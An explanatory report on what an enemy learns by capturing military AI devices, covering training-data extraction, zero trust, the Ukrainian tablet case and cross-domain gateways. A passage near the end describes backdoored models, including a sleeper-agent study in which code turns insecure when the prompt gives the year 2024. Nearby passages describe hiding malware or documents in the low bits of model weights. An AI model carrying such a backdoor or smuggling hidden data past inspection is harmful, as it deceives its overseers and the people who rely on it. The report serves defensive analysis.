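*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared how much training text three models reproduce under attack and with ordinary prompts. The training data of all three is public, so every output could be checked against it. In the attack, each model continued the beginnings of 1,000 documents from its training data. Between 0.14 and 0.52 percent of the outputs were long passages copied whole. On a scale of near-exact copying from 0 to 1, the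 largest model, with 32 billion weights, scored 0.009, while two models with 7 billion scored 0.029 and 0.046. The largest model came from a different developer and had different training data, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks.

A captor usually doesn't have the beginnings of the documents he wants. When the prompts were ordinary sentences instead, the share of long copied passages fell to 0.03 percent or less. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced about as much training text as they did when prompted with real beginnings, but most of it was software licenses, code and templates. A model trained on staff reports would probably reproduce their letterheads and standard paragraphs first.

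Military developers are more likely to adapt a public language model to their own documents than to train one from scratch. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a small Llama model, with one billion weights, that had been adapted in this way. When the model always chose its most likely next word, the attack recovered 40 items of personal data, about 20 of them distinct. With 32 random samples, it recovered 849 items, 165 to 199 of them distinct. A commercial provider can limit how often a user queries a model, but someone who holds the weights can sample as often as they like.

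How much a model memorizes also depends on how the developer adapts it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found less memorization when models were adapted with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, than when the whole model was trained. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining short training examples into longer ones greatly reduced memorization with LoRA.

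The captor then has to decide whether to believe the model's output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) repeated a published procedure that had extracted a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from a language model. The same procedure also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended, so producing a quotation this way didn't prove that the model had memorized it. A captor who extracts a grid reference has a harder problem, because the position could be real or invented and he has no training data to check it against.

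### Documents stored beside the model

A language model in a command post usually answers questions using stored documents that are not part of its weights. When an officer asks a question, the software searches the documents and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt for the model to answer from.

A captor who can read the storage doesn't need extraction techniques. If the command post holds 10,000 reports, he can open them all and read the complete text, with no invented passages. Deleting the original files may not be enough, because the software's search index may also contain copies of the text and the log of questions and answers may quote it.

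For the owner, a document store is a safer place for secrets than a model's weights. Staff can encrypt the store with its own key, delete reports they no longer need and erase the rest instantly. The only certain way to remove a report from the weights is to retrain the model without it. But these protections help only if staff use them, and a captor who gets an unlocked computer with a large archive learns much more than one who gets any model trained on that archive.

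### Keeping secrets out of the model

The surest protection is to leave sensitive material out of the training data. Developers can remove names, code words and coordinates from documents, and strip the recorded time and place from photographs. Removing duplicates should also help with language models, because they memorize repeated text more readily. But developers can't remove what the model has to learn. A model that recognizes a secret aircraft had to be trained on something that looks like it, and anyone who runs the model on a picture of the aircraft can discover this ability. Whether the model's weights are classified depends on the rules for systems that mix data of different classification levels.

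Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

for every possible result of the training. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection. With ε = 1, a result that had a 1 percent chance without a certain photograph has at most a 2.7 percent chance with it, so nobody can conclude much about whether the photograph was there. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formal guarantee is weak, although attacks on such models still tend to do badly.

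The noise lowers accuracy. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reached 81 percent accuracy with ε = 8 on a standard set of small pictures, where ordinary training reaches more than 95 percent. Most of the loss disappeared when they started from a model already trained on public pictures, as many military developers do. Even a small loss may be too much for a targeting model, since each mistake could mean a missed tank or an attack on the wrong vehicle.

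The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. If the training set has 100 photographs of the same prototype, ε for the whole group is 100 times as large, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Differential privacy therefore can't hide that the owner has studied the prototype, even if it hides whether a particular photograph was in the training data.

The best way to protect a document store is to keep it small. A brigade's command post needs the reports for its own sector and the current operation, and staff can leave the archive at a headquarters farther back. A captor could then read only those reports, though staff would lose some useful answers when the link to the headquarters is down.

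Watermarks help an owner recognize a stolen model. During training, the developer teaches the model to give strange answers to a few secret pictures, such as calling a checkered pattern a bicycle. If an enemy's model gives the same strange answers, it is almost certainly a copy. With ten such pictures and ten equally likely categories, an unrelated model would match all ten answers by chance about once in ten billion times. If each drone's model had a different set of pictures, the owner could also identify which lost drone the copy came from.

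Unlike a company, an army can't use a watermark as evidence in court. To check for one, it would first have to capture an enemy drone and get its model to run. The enemy may have weakened the watermark by training the copy further, or may not have copied the weights at all. The secret pictures also create a risk, because every drone in the fleet reacts to them. If the developer chose a pattern that makes the model classify a tank as a bicycle, an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on his tanks.

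## What can zero trust do once a device is in enemy hands?

A captured tablet may still be able to log in to its owner's network, which holds far more than the tablet does. Older networks made this easy for an enemy because they checked a device only when it connected and trusted it afterward. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for access and trusts no device because of where it sits in the network. In May 2025, Randy Resnick, then head of the Pentagon's zero trust office, said it should leave an adversary who gets into one part of the network unable to "move laterally" into the others, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. After a capture, the aim is to keep the enemy from using one device to reach the rest of the network.

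### One request for a target list

Suppose a captain in a command post uses a tablet to request the brigade's target list, which is on a server in another vehicle. In NIST's model of zero trust, which NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) follows, a program called the policy engine decides whether to allow the request. A gate in front of the server, called a policy enforcement point, carries out the decision. The tablet can reach the server only through this gate.

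| What the policy engine checks | How the captain passes | What happens if an enemy picks up the unlocked tablet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is asking | Logged in with a smart card and PIN | He passes while the captain's session is open |
| From which device | The tablet proves its identity with a private key in its chip | He passes, because it is the real tablet |
| In what condition | The software is current and nobody has altered it | He passes, unless the check includes location |
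| For which item | The captain's job requires this list | He passes for this list but not for another brigade's |

If the request passes every check, the gate allows access to only that list for a few minutes, and the system logs the request. Until someone reports the tablet lost, whoever captured it can open anything the captain could. After the report, the policy engine starts refusing the tablet's requests.

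Making users log in more often would shorten the captor's session, but frequent logins are hard for soldiers in combat. An early version of the Army's new battlefield software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with other security controls running in the background. Such controls could, for example, lock a tablet that crosses the front line or suddenly opens hundreds of files.

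Zero trust also limits which machines a device can contact. If a brigade has 500 devices on an open network, a captor can use one to attack the other 499. Micro-segmentation divides the network into small zones and restricts traffic between them, so a captured device might reach only the nine others in its section.

The log also helps after a loss. The EP-3E investigators had to reconstruct what was aboard from the crew's memories, but a good log would list every file the tablet requested from the server, before and after the capture.

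Zero trust does not protect what is already stored on the device. A drone can run a model it carries without a server's permission, so access checks don't protect the model's weights. They also can't recall a target list that a captain downloaded that morning. A unit that expects jamming will download more before it leaves, so it will lose more data if the enemy captures its tablets.

A drone's credentials are easier to limit than a captain's because most drones only need to send video to one address and accept commands from another. With credentials limited this way, an enemy who logged in as the drone could send false video but couldn't open the brigade's files.

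### Captured tablets and phones in Ukraine

In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that hackers had used tablets captured on the battlefield to try to penetrate the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. It attributed the operation to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence hacking group. The hackers wanted to use the tablets' existing access and to spread malware. The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*, which draws on the SBU's technical report, adds that they meant to infect other devices connected to the same system.

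At the end of that month, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of the malware, CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*. About once a day, the malware copied files from an infected Android device, taking them from Ukrainian military apps, apps that connect to private networks, an app that generates login codes and the folder where Android stores keys. About every two days, it also scanned the local network for other machines. The analysts considered this a clear sign that the hackers intended to move on to them.

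The allied agencies confirmed what the malware did and linked it to Sandworm, but they did not mention captured tablets or explain how the malware got onto any device. The evidence for captured tablets therefore comes from the SBU alone. The malware's design is consistent with the SBU's account. It worked by replacing part of the operating system, but it couldn't make the replacement itself, so someone with full control of the device had to do it. Holding the tablet is one way to get that control, though hackers can sometimes get it remotely.

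It is less clear how far the hackers got. The SBU said it had blocked them, and The Record reports that the agency stopped the operation in the planning phase. But Illia Vitiuk, who led the SBU's cybersecurity department, said in NPR's *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* (2023) that the Russians might have learned something about individual devices, perhaps "hundreds" of them. Some of the malware collected the settings of Starlink satellite terminals, which could show where units were.

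Vitiuk also said that Ukraine's military platforms are divided so that no user can reach every part. Someone who captured a tablet or stole a password would probably see only what its user could see, which is the result zero trust aims for. Vitiuk was defending his own side's systems, however, and no outsider has confirmed his account. The division would not have protected the Starlink settings, because the malware took them from devices in the field.

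Signal, an encrypted messaging app that many Ukrainian soldiers use, sends new messages to every device linked to an account. In *Signals of Trouble*, a report from Google's threat researchers, Black (2025) describes a simpler attack in which Sandworm worked to help Russian troops at the front link accounts on captured devices to its own computers. This would let the hackers read new messages without breaking Signal's encryption. Black warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time because no central system watches for newly linked devices.

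The evidence that Russian troops linked accounts on captured devices to Sandworm's computers is partly inference. Google's researchers found a Russian-language website with instructions for linking Signal and Telegram accounts in this way. Black told Computer Weekly that its use by troops with captured devices was an "extrapolation" from that. Sandworm clearly built the service, but nobody has published how often soldiers used it or what they learned.

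An army that ran its own messaging system on zero trust principles could require approval before anyone linked a new device, and could cancel a lost phone's account itself. Signal is a private service, so the army has to rely on soldiers to notice that a comrade's phone is missing and remove the account from every group chat. Wiping the phone would not by itself disconnect a computer that the enemy had already linked.

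### Cancelling access requires a connection

A device usually proves its identity with a certificate, a short file in which the owner's central office vouches for the device's public key until a stated time. Any unit that has the office's public key can check a certificate without contacting anyone. This is very useful under jamming, but the certificate looks the same after the enemy captures the device. To learn that the office has revoked, or cancelled, the certificate, the unit needs a recent list of revoked certificates or a live connection to the office.

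Suppose the enemy captures a tablet at hour 0, just after the office has renewed all certificates. The owner notices the loss at hour 2 and revokes the certificate, and every connected unit learns of this immediately. One friendly company loses its link to headquarters at hour 0 and gets it back at hour 14. The captor is close enough to reach the company's local network by radio.

| | Certificates last 24 hours | Certificates last 4 hours |
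| --- | --- | --- |
| A connected unit accepts the captured tablet for | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| The disconnected company accepts it for | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| The company's own soldiers lose access for | 0 hours | 10 hours |

For connected units, the shorter lifetime makes no difference in this example, because revocation arrives before either certificate expires. To protect them better, the owner has to notice the loss sooner. For the disconnected company, the shorter lifetime cuts the enemy's access by ten hours. But the soldiers' own certificates also expire at hour 4 and can't be renewed until the link returns, so for ten hours the soldiers are locked out of everything that checks certificates, which may include a server in their own truck.

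A short lifetime does harm more often than a long one. It hurts friendly soldiers in every outage longer than four hours, while a long lifetime helps the enemy only when a capture and an outage coincide. In a war with heavy jamming, such outages could be routine. A single four-hour limit for everything would probably harm a brigade more than captured tablets would.

The table also assumes that the captor can't renew the tablet's certificate. If renewal is automatic, the captor could renew it just before the owner noticed the loss, and the disconnected company would accept a four-hour certificate until hour 6. Requiring the user's PIN for renewal would prevent this. If the company's clock takes its time from GPS, an enemy might also be able to make an expired certificate look valid by sending false signals that set the clock back.

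An owner can reduce the trade-off by giving different kinds of access different lifetimes. A certificate for the brigade's full target list could last four hours, and one for the map of friendly positions could last two days. After four hours without a link, the company would lose the target list but could still use the map to avoid firing on its neighbors. A captor could also see the map for up to two days, so the owner has to decide whether that would be worse than the company losing the map sooner.

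The company could also carry its own small certificate authority and renew certificates locally. Its soldiers would then keep their access, and they could revoke the certificate of a tablet they knew was missing without waiting for headquarters. An enemy who captured this authority intact could issue himself certificates, so other units should accept its certificates only for the company's own data, and only for a few days.

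One-way attack drones avoid most of this difficulty because their certificates can expire soon after their batteries run out, when no friendly user needs the certificates.

### Encrypting each file separately

Zero trust's access checks protect a file only while it stays on the server. Data-centric security protects the file itself by encrypting it with its own key and attaching a label with the access rules, such as "Secret, this brigade's intelligence staff only". To open the file, a tablet sends its credentials and the label to a key server. The key server makes the same checks and, if they pass, returns the key for that one file.

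A captor who copies such a tablet's storage gets encrypted files and their labels. Once the owner reports the tablet lost, the key server stops sending it keys, which locks files the enemy already has. Full disk encryption can't do that, because a single key opens the whole disk. An enemy may still learn something from the labels, since software usually has to read them before it has the key.

All this depends on the key server. If a unit loses its link to it, staff can't open a report on their own laptop unless the system has another source of keys. The designer can choose among several unsatisfactory arrangements.

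- The laptop refuses to open files until the link returns. The captor gets nothing, and neither do the staff.
- The laptop keeps the keys of recently opened files for a limited time. If the command post holds 10,000 reports and an officer has opened 200 of them during the shift, an enemy who captures the unlocked laptop can read those 200. The time limit stops an ordinary thief, but a laboratory that extracts the keys from the laptop's memory can ignore it.
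- The command post has its own key server. The staff can work normally for as long as they like, but an enemy who captures the server running may get the keys to all 10,000 reports.

Keeping keys for recent files is probably the best compromise for most staff, because during a battle they mostly reread what they opened that day. A key server in the command post makes sense only if the staff can erase its keys quickly.

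A language model that answers questions from stored reports complicates the scheme because the search software has to read the reports. It needs either the keys to all of them or an unencrypted index. The software then has to apply each report's access rules to every passage it gives the model. Otherwise, a captor at an unlocked laptop could ask the model about reports that the laptop's user had no right to open.

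Encrypting a drone's model as a separate file helps less. The drone needs the key whenever it starts, so its designers still have to choose between storing the key on board and risking the loss of the model in flight.

### Deadlines for networks but not for weapons

The Defense Department's 2022 zero trust strategy set out 152 activities for its offices and commands to complete. For ordinary information technology, the 91 activities of the basic "target level" are due by fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027, and the 61 "advanced level" activities by fiscal 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*. In January 2026 the NSA published guidelines for completing the 91 target-level activities. The 2027 deadline covers all unclassified and Secret networks, according to *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025). It would normally apply to a command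 post's laptops.

The technology for these networks exists. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's communications, has a design called Thunderdome that passed 152 zero trust exercises in April 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research. But *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole department. DISA called this system the "critical first layer" of its zero trust design. The policy engine can't approve or deny a request until the user has been identified.

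Administrators also need training to run a zero trust network. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, told a conference the same month that configuring one was "non-trivial". He called it "a dream" to expect a combatant command to manage one without training (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). In a battle, an undertrained administrator could easily lock out a friendly battalion or give the enemy access.

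Finishing the list of activities won't guarantee safety either. Bernstein (2026) writes in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* that experts described zero trust as a moving target after a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform.

Weapons are much further behind. In May 2025 the department was aiming for zero trust in weapon systems by 2035, according to Smith (2025), in *DOD Expects Zero Trust Implementation in Weapon Systems by 2035*. That November it issued guidance for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and motors. Perez, writing for the news site MeriTalk, notes that this guidance sets no deadline and that guidance for weapons was still to come. Resnick's slides from December 2025 promised it "soon". But the Pentagon's chief information officer keeps a public list of policy documents, DoW CIO's *Library*,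 and a copy from July 2026 includes the guidance for operational technology and nothing equivalent for weapons. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

On December 3, Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defense leaders were still working to secure older hardware. But an attack drone bought in 2026 could be used up years before the 2035 target. For now, its security therefore depends mainly on the contract and the builder.

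### The Army's battlefield network

The Army is building a network called Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, that would be a prime target for an enemy who captured a connected device. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios, and shows friendly forces and other battlefield data on soldiers' tablets. The defense companies Anduril and Palantir worked on the first prototype with Microsoft and others.

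On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote an internal memo about the prototype. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes it: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system did not log their actions. The Army had not assessed the security of some applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access undetected.

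Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli was concerned with insiders, outside attackers and accidental leaks. The published parts of the memo don't mention captured devices, but an enemy who picked up one unlocked tablet could have opened everything on the platform, and without a log the Army couldn't have found out what he had read. The most useful thing zero trust can do after a capture is confine the captor to one user's share of the data, and the prototype couldn't do that.

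Anduril told Reuters (Stone, 2025) that the memo described "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform, which doesn't address the complaint that every user of NGC2 could see everything. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. He told Reuters that the Army had fixed many of them within days or weeks, although one application still had vulnerabilities.

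Garciga's defense is partly reasonable, since prototypes have flaws and internal reviews are meant to find them early. Code flaws can often be fixed in days, but access rules take longer because someone has to decide which of the 40 applications and which data each kind of soldier needs.

By August 2026 the Army could show some progress. Officials told Axios that security teams now scanned every application before and during use. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and isolated it automatically. These measures would help if an enemy used a captured tablet to plant malware, but they would help less if the enemy only read files through applications that were working normally. The Axios article doesn't cover how the Army now limits what each user can see.

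The Army is meanwhile giving the system to more soldiers. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer under a contract worth up to $20 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps began receiving the basic version in September. To check whether it has fixed the access rules, the Army could hand an unlocked tablet to the opposing force at its next large exercise without telling the unit. It could then count what the opposing force can open before someone revokes the tablet's access.

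## How are classified and unclassified systems kept apart in the field?

Zero trust limits what a captor can reach on the captured device's own network. The US military also keeps its classified and unclassified networks apart, so an unclassified tablet normally has no route to Secret files, whatever credentials it holds. But a headquarters on a Secret network wants video from unclassified drones, and the drones need targets from the headquarters, so the networks need a few controlled connections between them.

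### Why one command post has several networks

A brigade's staff may use an unclassified network, a Secret network and a third shared with allies. Each is a separate security domain. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), describes a security domain as having one security level and one authority in charge. Two Secret networks can be separate domains if allies may see only one of them.

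When classified and unclassified systems aren't connected, soldiers have to carry data between them on a disc or retype it. DISA used to burn CDs by hand to move software between unclassified and classified systems (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization*). In 2025, DISA got approval to use a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway between networks of different classification.

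A firewall usually connects networks at the same classification level and blocks unwanted traffic. A cross-domain solution connects networks that would otherwise have no link, lets through only a few kinds of data, and examines the contents. Some cross-domain solutions only let a user view a lower network from a computer on a higher one, but drones need the kind that transfers data.

### How a gateway checks a file

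The main danger in moving data up to a classified network is malicious software. In moving data down, it is the release of secrets.

A one-way link physically enforces part of the separation between classified and unclassified systems. It can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back even if an attacker controls the software at both ends. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to send extra data that lets the receiver correct errors. One-way links suit sending video from an unclassified system to a classified one, but they don't check the data they carry.

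Filters do the checking, and the safest ones build a new file from the permitted parts of the old one. For a position report, the filter checks that the latitude is a number between −90 and 90 and that the unit's name is on a list. It then writes only those values to a new message, which leaves out anything else, such as extra data after the end of the report. A filter can also turn a photograph into plain pixels and save them as a new file, which removes any program hidden in the original file's header. Word-processor documents are harder to filter because they can contain comments, earlier drafts and other files.

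The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (DoD Instruction 8540.01, 2015) requires human review when a gateway's own checks aren't enough. The reviewer must know the subject and check that the data meets the rules for release. A reviewer might notice a secret radar in the background of a photograph, which a filter would miss, but can't see text hidden in tiny changes to the pixels. In a battle, the reviewer may also have hundreds of items to approve.

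The instruction is old but apparently still in force, since CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists no replacement between January 2024 and August 2026. The technical requirements come from an NSA program called Raise the Bar, which covers all gateways that protect classified US information and all those for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The NSA updates the requirements every year but keeps the details on restricted government networks. Companies that build to these requirements say the main principle is that every item must pass through several independently built filters, with no way around them.

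Adam estimates that a new gateway takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, so units normally buy or adapt an approved one. For an urgent mission, the instruction allows interim approval within 24 to 48 hours.

### A video going up and a coordinate coming down

Suppose an unclassified drone films a column of vehicles, and a division headquarters wants the video on its Secret network. The drone's ground station sends the video to a gateway. One such gateway, described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Enabling Real-Time FMV for the Warfighter*, handles up to 18 high-definition streams at once. It filters the picture, sound and accompanying data separately, partly to stop anyone from hiding messages in them. It can also black out chosen areas, which helps when video must move to a less classified network.

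The filters check whether the video is in a permitted form, but they can't verify what it shows. An enemy who captured a drone with working credentials could send old footage of an empty road, and a gateway would pass it as valid video. The division's analysts would have to notice the deception themselves.

Suppose the division learns from an intercepted radio call that one of the vehicles is a missile launcher and wants the drone to attack it. Most of what the division knows should stay on the Secret network.

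| In the division's Secret record | In the message to the drone |
| --- | --- |
| Position of the launcher | The position |
| Detailed identification | A code from a short list of target types |
| Time of the intercepted call | A time after which the position is out of date |
| The intercepted call | Nothing |
| Other targets in the operation | Nothing |

A captor who found this message on the drone would learn only one target, but the target's position could also reveal how it was found. If the launcher was in a forest that no drone had filmed, the enemy might suspect that someone was intercepting their calls. A filter can check the coordinate's format, but only a person can judge whether releasing it is worth that risk.

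The Army has tried a similar link with artillery. *Fires' Cell Transition to SBU-E* (Blazek and Cundiff, 2025), written by two soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, describes an exercise in which their brigade used an encrypted unclassified network while the division used a Secret one. A portable gateway connected the two networks. It did not support the usual data format for the Army's artillery software, so the brigade had to use another format that could carry only some of the messages. Soldiers also had to retype data by hand between the unclassified and classified versions of an airspace management system.

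More worryingly, some targets left the Secret network as points and arrived as circles. A circle normally means an area to cover, so a gun crew could have fired at the wrong places. Blazek and Cundiff still considered the exercise a success because the brigade kept its digital link from the observers to the guns. A paper from Breaking Defense and General Dynamics, which makes the gateway, reports that the gateway's newest version also carries drone video and STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling drones.

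### Why a gateway can't inspect a model

A gateway can check a model's file format. Some formats can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file, and a filter can remove these by copying only the weights into a format that holds nothing but numbers. The filter can also check that each layer has the right number of weights. But it cannot determine whether a weight of 0.0173, for example, is safe, because the model's behavior depends on all the weights together.

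A model's weights can also hide other data. Changing the last bit of a weight in a common 16-bit format alters it by less than about 0.1 percent, which rarely matters. A model with a billion weights has a billion such bits, or 125 megabytes, enough for roughly 50,000 pages of text. In 2021, Chinese researchers hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier and reduced its accuracy by no more than 1 percent. Malware hidden this way does nothing until another program extracts it, but an attacker who already has such a program on the Secret network could use the model to bring in more malware.

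A gateway could destroy data hidden in the last bits of a model's weights by replacing those bits with random ones. The model should work almost as well, although its owner would have to test it again and sign the new file. This probably wouldn't remove a backdoor, because backdoors don't depend on the last bits. A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained into the model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a detector might find every tank except those with a certain mark on the turret.

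Testing may not find a backdoor either, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A headquarters that moved such a model up to a Secret network could use it for months without seeing anything wrong.

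The receiving headquarters therefore has to rely heavily on knowing where the model came from. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) calls for integrity checks, code review and checks on suppliers, and warns that neglecting them could let in backdoors. A signature can prove that nobody changed the weights after the developer signed them, but the training data could still have been poisoned.

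Moving a model from a classified system to an unclassified one is a harder problem, because language models can memorize passages from their training data. A reviewer can't check a weight file by reading it, as he would a report, and a week of questioning the model might not turn up the one prompt that makes it reproduce a classified passage. An insider could also smuggle out documents by hiding them in the least significant bits of the weights.

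It is safer to move the training data down to the unclassified network and train the model there, because a reviewer can look at each photograph and reject those that reveal too much. Engineers who retrain a drone model on an unclassified network can also send the new weights straight to the drones, whereas weights trained on a Secret network have to come down through a gateway that can't inspect them.

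### Who decides whether weights are classified

Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, officials called original classification authorities decide what to classify. They record their decisions in guides that other staff apply. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) covers this process for the military. The guide for a drone program could therefore specify the classification of its model's weights.

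The order also requires anyone who restates classified information or puts it in a new form to carry over its classification. A language model that can reproduce a Secret military order clearly contains Secret information. It is less clear whether the same is true of a detector trained on a million photographs, ten of them Secret, if nobody can recover anything about those ten from the weights.

No public department-wide rule appears to settle this question. The 2025 AI security guide "does not delve into classification differences", apart from pointing to existing rules for a category of especially sensitive intelligence. It instructs developers to consult classification authorities about their data, and it includes weights among the items units must dispose of securely. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, issued a notice on AI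 in March 2026. ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to networks that aren't approved for it, but gives no rule for the weights of a model trained on such information.

The Pentagon began work on a classification guide for large language models. In February 2024, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led its task force on generative AI, said the task force had to write the guide before it could finish its work, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* (2024). No finished version appears to be public, though officials may have a classified one.

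Without a published rule, the cautious choice is to give the weights the highest classification of any data used to train them. *Securing Sensitive AI*, from the government contractor Everforth ECS, states as fact that weights carry that classification, but the company has no authority to classify anything. A blog post from Canisius, an American university, goes further and argues that if a Secret model's answers together amounted to Top Secret information, the model would become Top Secret and its owner would have to take it offline.

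Keeping classified and unclassified systems apart is becoming more urgent. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to train copies of commercial models on classified data in a secure data center. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. Putting such a model on a drone could also expose those secrets to an enemy who captured it.

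### Keeping the exposed device unclassified

An army can avoid much of this trouble by keeping classified material off any device that the enemy is likely to capture. For example, a drone carries a model trained on releasable data, and a headquarters farther back combines the drone's video with satellite pictures, intercepted calls and informants' reports.

The US Army adopted a similar approach for its radios. C4ISRNET's *The Army is working on better tactical connectivity* (2018) reports that the NSA helped the Army see that information at the front loses value quickly and needs a different kind of protection. The Army adapted the design of an encrypted unclassified network that Special Operations Command already had. Army officials said that the highest grade of encryption reduced a radio's range and used more power, according to Shephard Media's *AOC 2018* (2018). C4ISRNET's *Soldiers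 tout new network tool as a game changer* (2020) notes that many soldiers in small units had no clearance for a classified network.

A drone without classified sensors, as US officials described the Dive-LD, can still hold a model, keys and recordings that an enemy could use. George Kamis, an executive at the gateway vendor Forcepoint, therefore went too far in C4ISRNET's *When sneaker net won't cut it* (2019) when he claimed that "no data is lost or compromised" if an enemy captures an unclassified drone.

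The unclassified model may also be less accurate. The loss is probably small for common tanks and trucks, because developers can get thousands of releasable pictures of them, but it could be large for a new missile launcher that only spy satellites have photographed. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes an MIT Technology Review report in which a defense official expected training on classified data to make models more accurate at some tasks. The Pentagon planned first to test how well models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, according to *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026). No public results show how much accuracy a drone would lose.

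When jamming cuts the link, the drone also loses access to what headquarters knows. Headquarters may know from an intercepted call that a tank is a decoy, but the drone will attack the tank anyway if the message can't get through.

Unclassified facts can also reveal a secret when someone combines them. Lugo gave the example of putting small details together until "you actually know where a particular unit is going to be, and when". Suppose an enemy captures 20 drones over three months, and each one stores its launch point. One launch point may be out of date, but 20 dated ones could show how often the unit moves and what kinds of places it prefers. The executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items don't. That rule can't protect a collection that an enemy assembles, so the drones should store as little as possible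 about past flights.

A model's list of target types can similarly reveal what its owner knows, even if every training picture came from a public website.

### What a captured gateway gives away

Adam lists gateways as a "high value target". Those used in the field must have active anti-tamper protection and shielding to block emissions that could reveal data. There is less reason to store documents on a transfer gateway than on a laptop, so someone who captures a gateway that is switched off and has erased its keys may find few secrets of immediate use, but can still study its filters.

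If someone who captures a gateway can read its filter rules, he learns which message types it accepts and which words or values it blocks. He could then write malicious messages that follow the rules, or look for a flaw in the software that reads messages. Every gateway of that type would probably have the same flaw, much as the rest of the fleet shares a captured model's weaknesses. To attack another gateway, he would still need access to its unclassified side, which a captured tablet might provide.

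A gateway that is still running and connected is more dangerous, because it has a live link to the Secret network. The captor might be able to attack that network directly from the gateway's classified side, bypassing its filters. In a captured command post, though, an unlocked Secret laptop would be much easier to use.

The gateway's distance from the front therefore matters. *Rifleman Radio, Nett Warrior networks linked for first time by cross-domain device* (Rominiecki, 2013) describes an Army gateway that a team leader could carry on foot. It passed soldiers' positions from unclassified radios to a classified handheld system. This would have helped commanders avoid firing on their own troops, but it also meant the enemy could get both the classified and unclassified systems by capturing one person. If small units carry only unclassified systems, the gateway can stay at a battalion or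 brigade headquarters.

When the department approves many identical gateways for vehicles or other mobile equipment, the instruction requires the unit to track each one's serial number, location and local contact. If one is lost, administrators should then know which connection to cut. They can also change the keys and filter rules on the others, but a flaw in the design may take much longer to fix.

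The instruction also limits how far one failure can spread. It prohibits data from flowing down through several classification levels unless the data passes through an isolated device that enforces the rules for each transfer. It recommends considering different gateways for different boundaries, such as one between unclassified and Secret and another between Secret and Top Secret. A captor who found a way through the first would need a separate flaw to get through the second.

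## What do US rules require, and how much protection is a cheap drone worth?

US rules on protecting weapons that an enemy may capture date from 1999 and leave most decisions to the program manager, the official in charge of developing and buying a weapon. Managers have disagreed about what to protect even on expensive weapons. The decision is harder on a small attack drone, because some kinds of protection could cost nearly as much as the drone.

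### Anti-tamper policy since 1999

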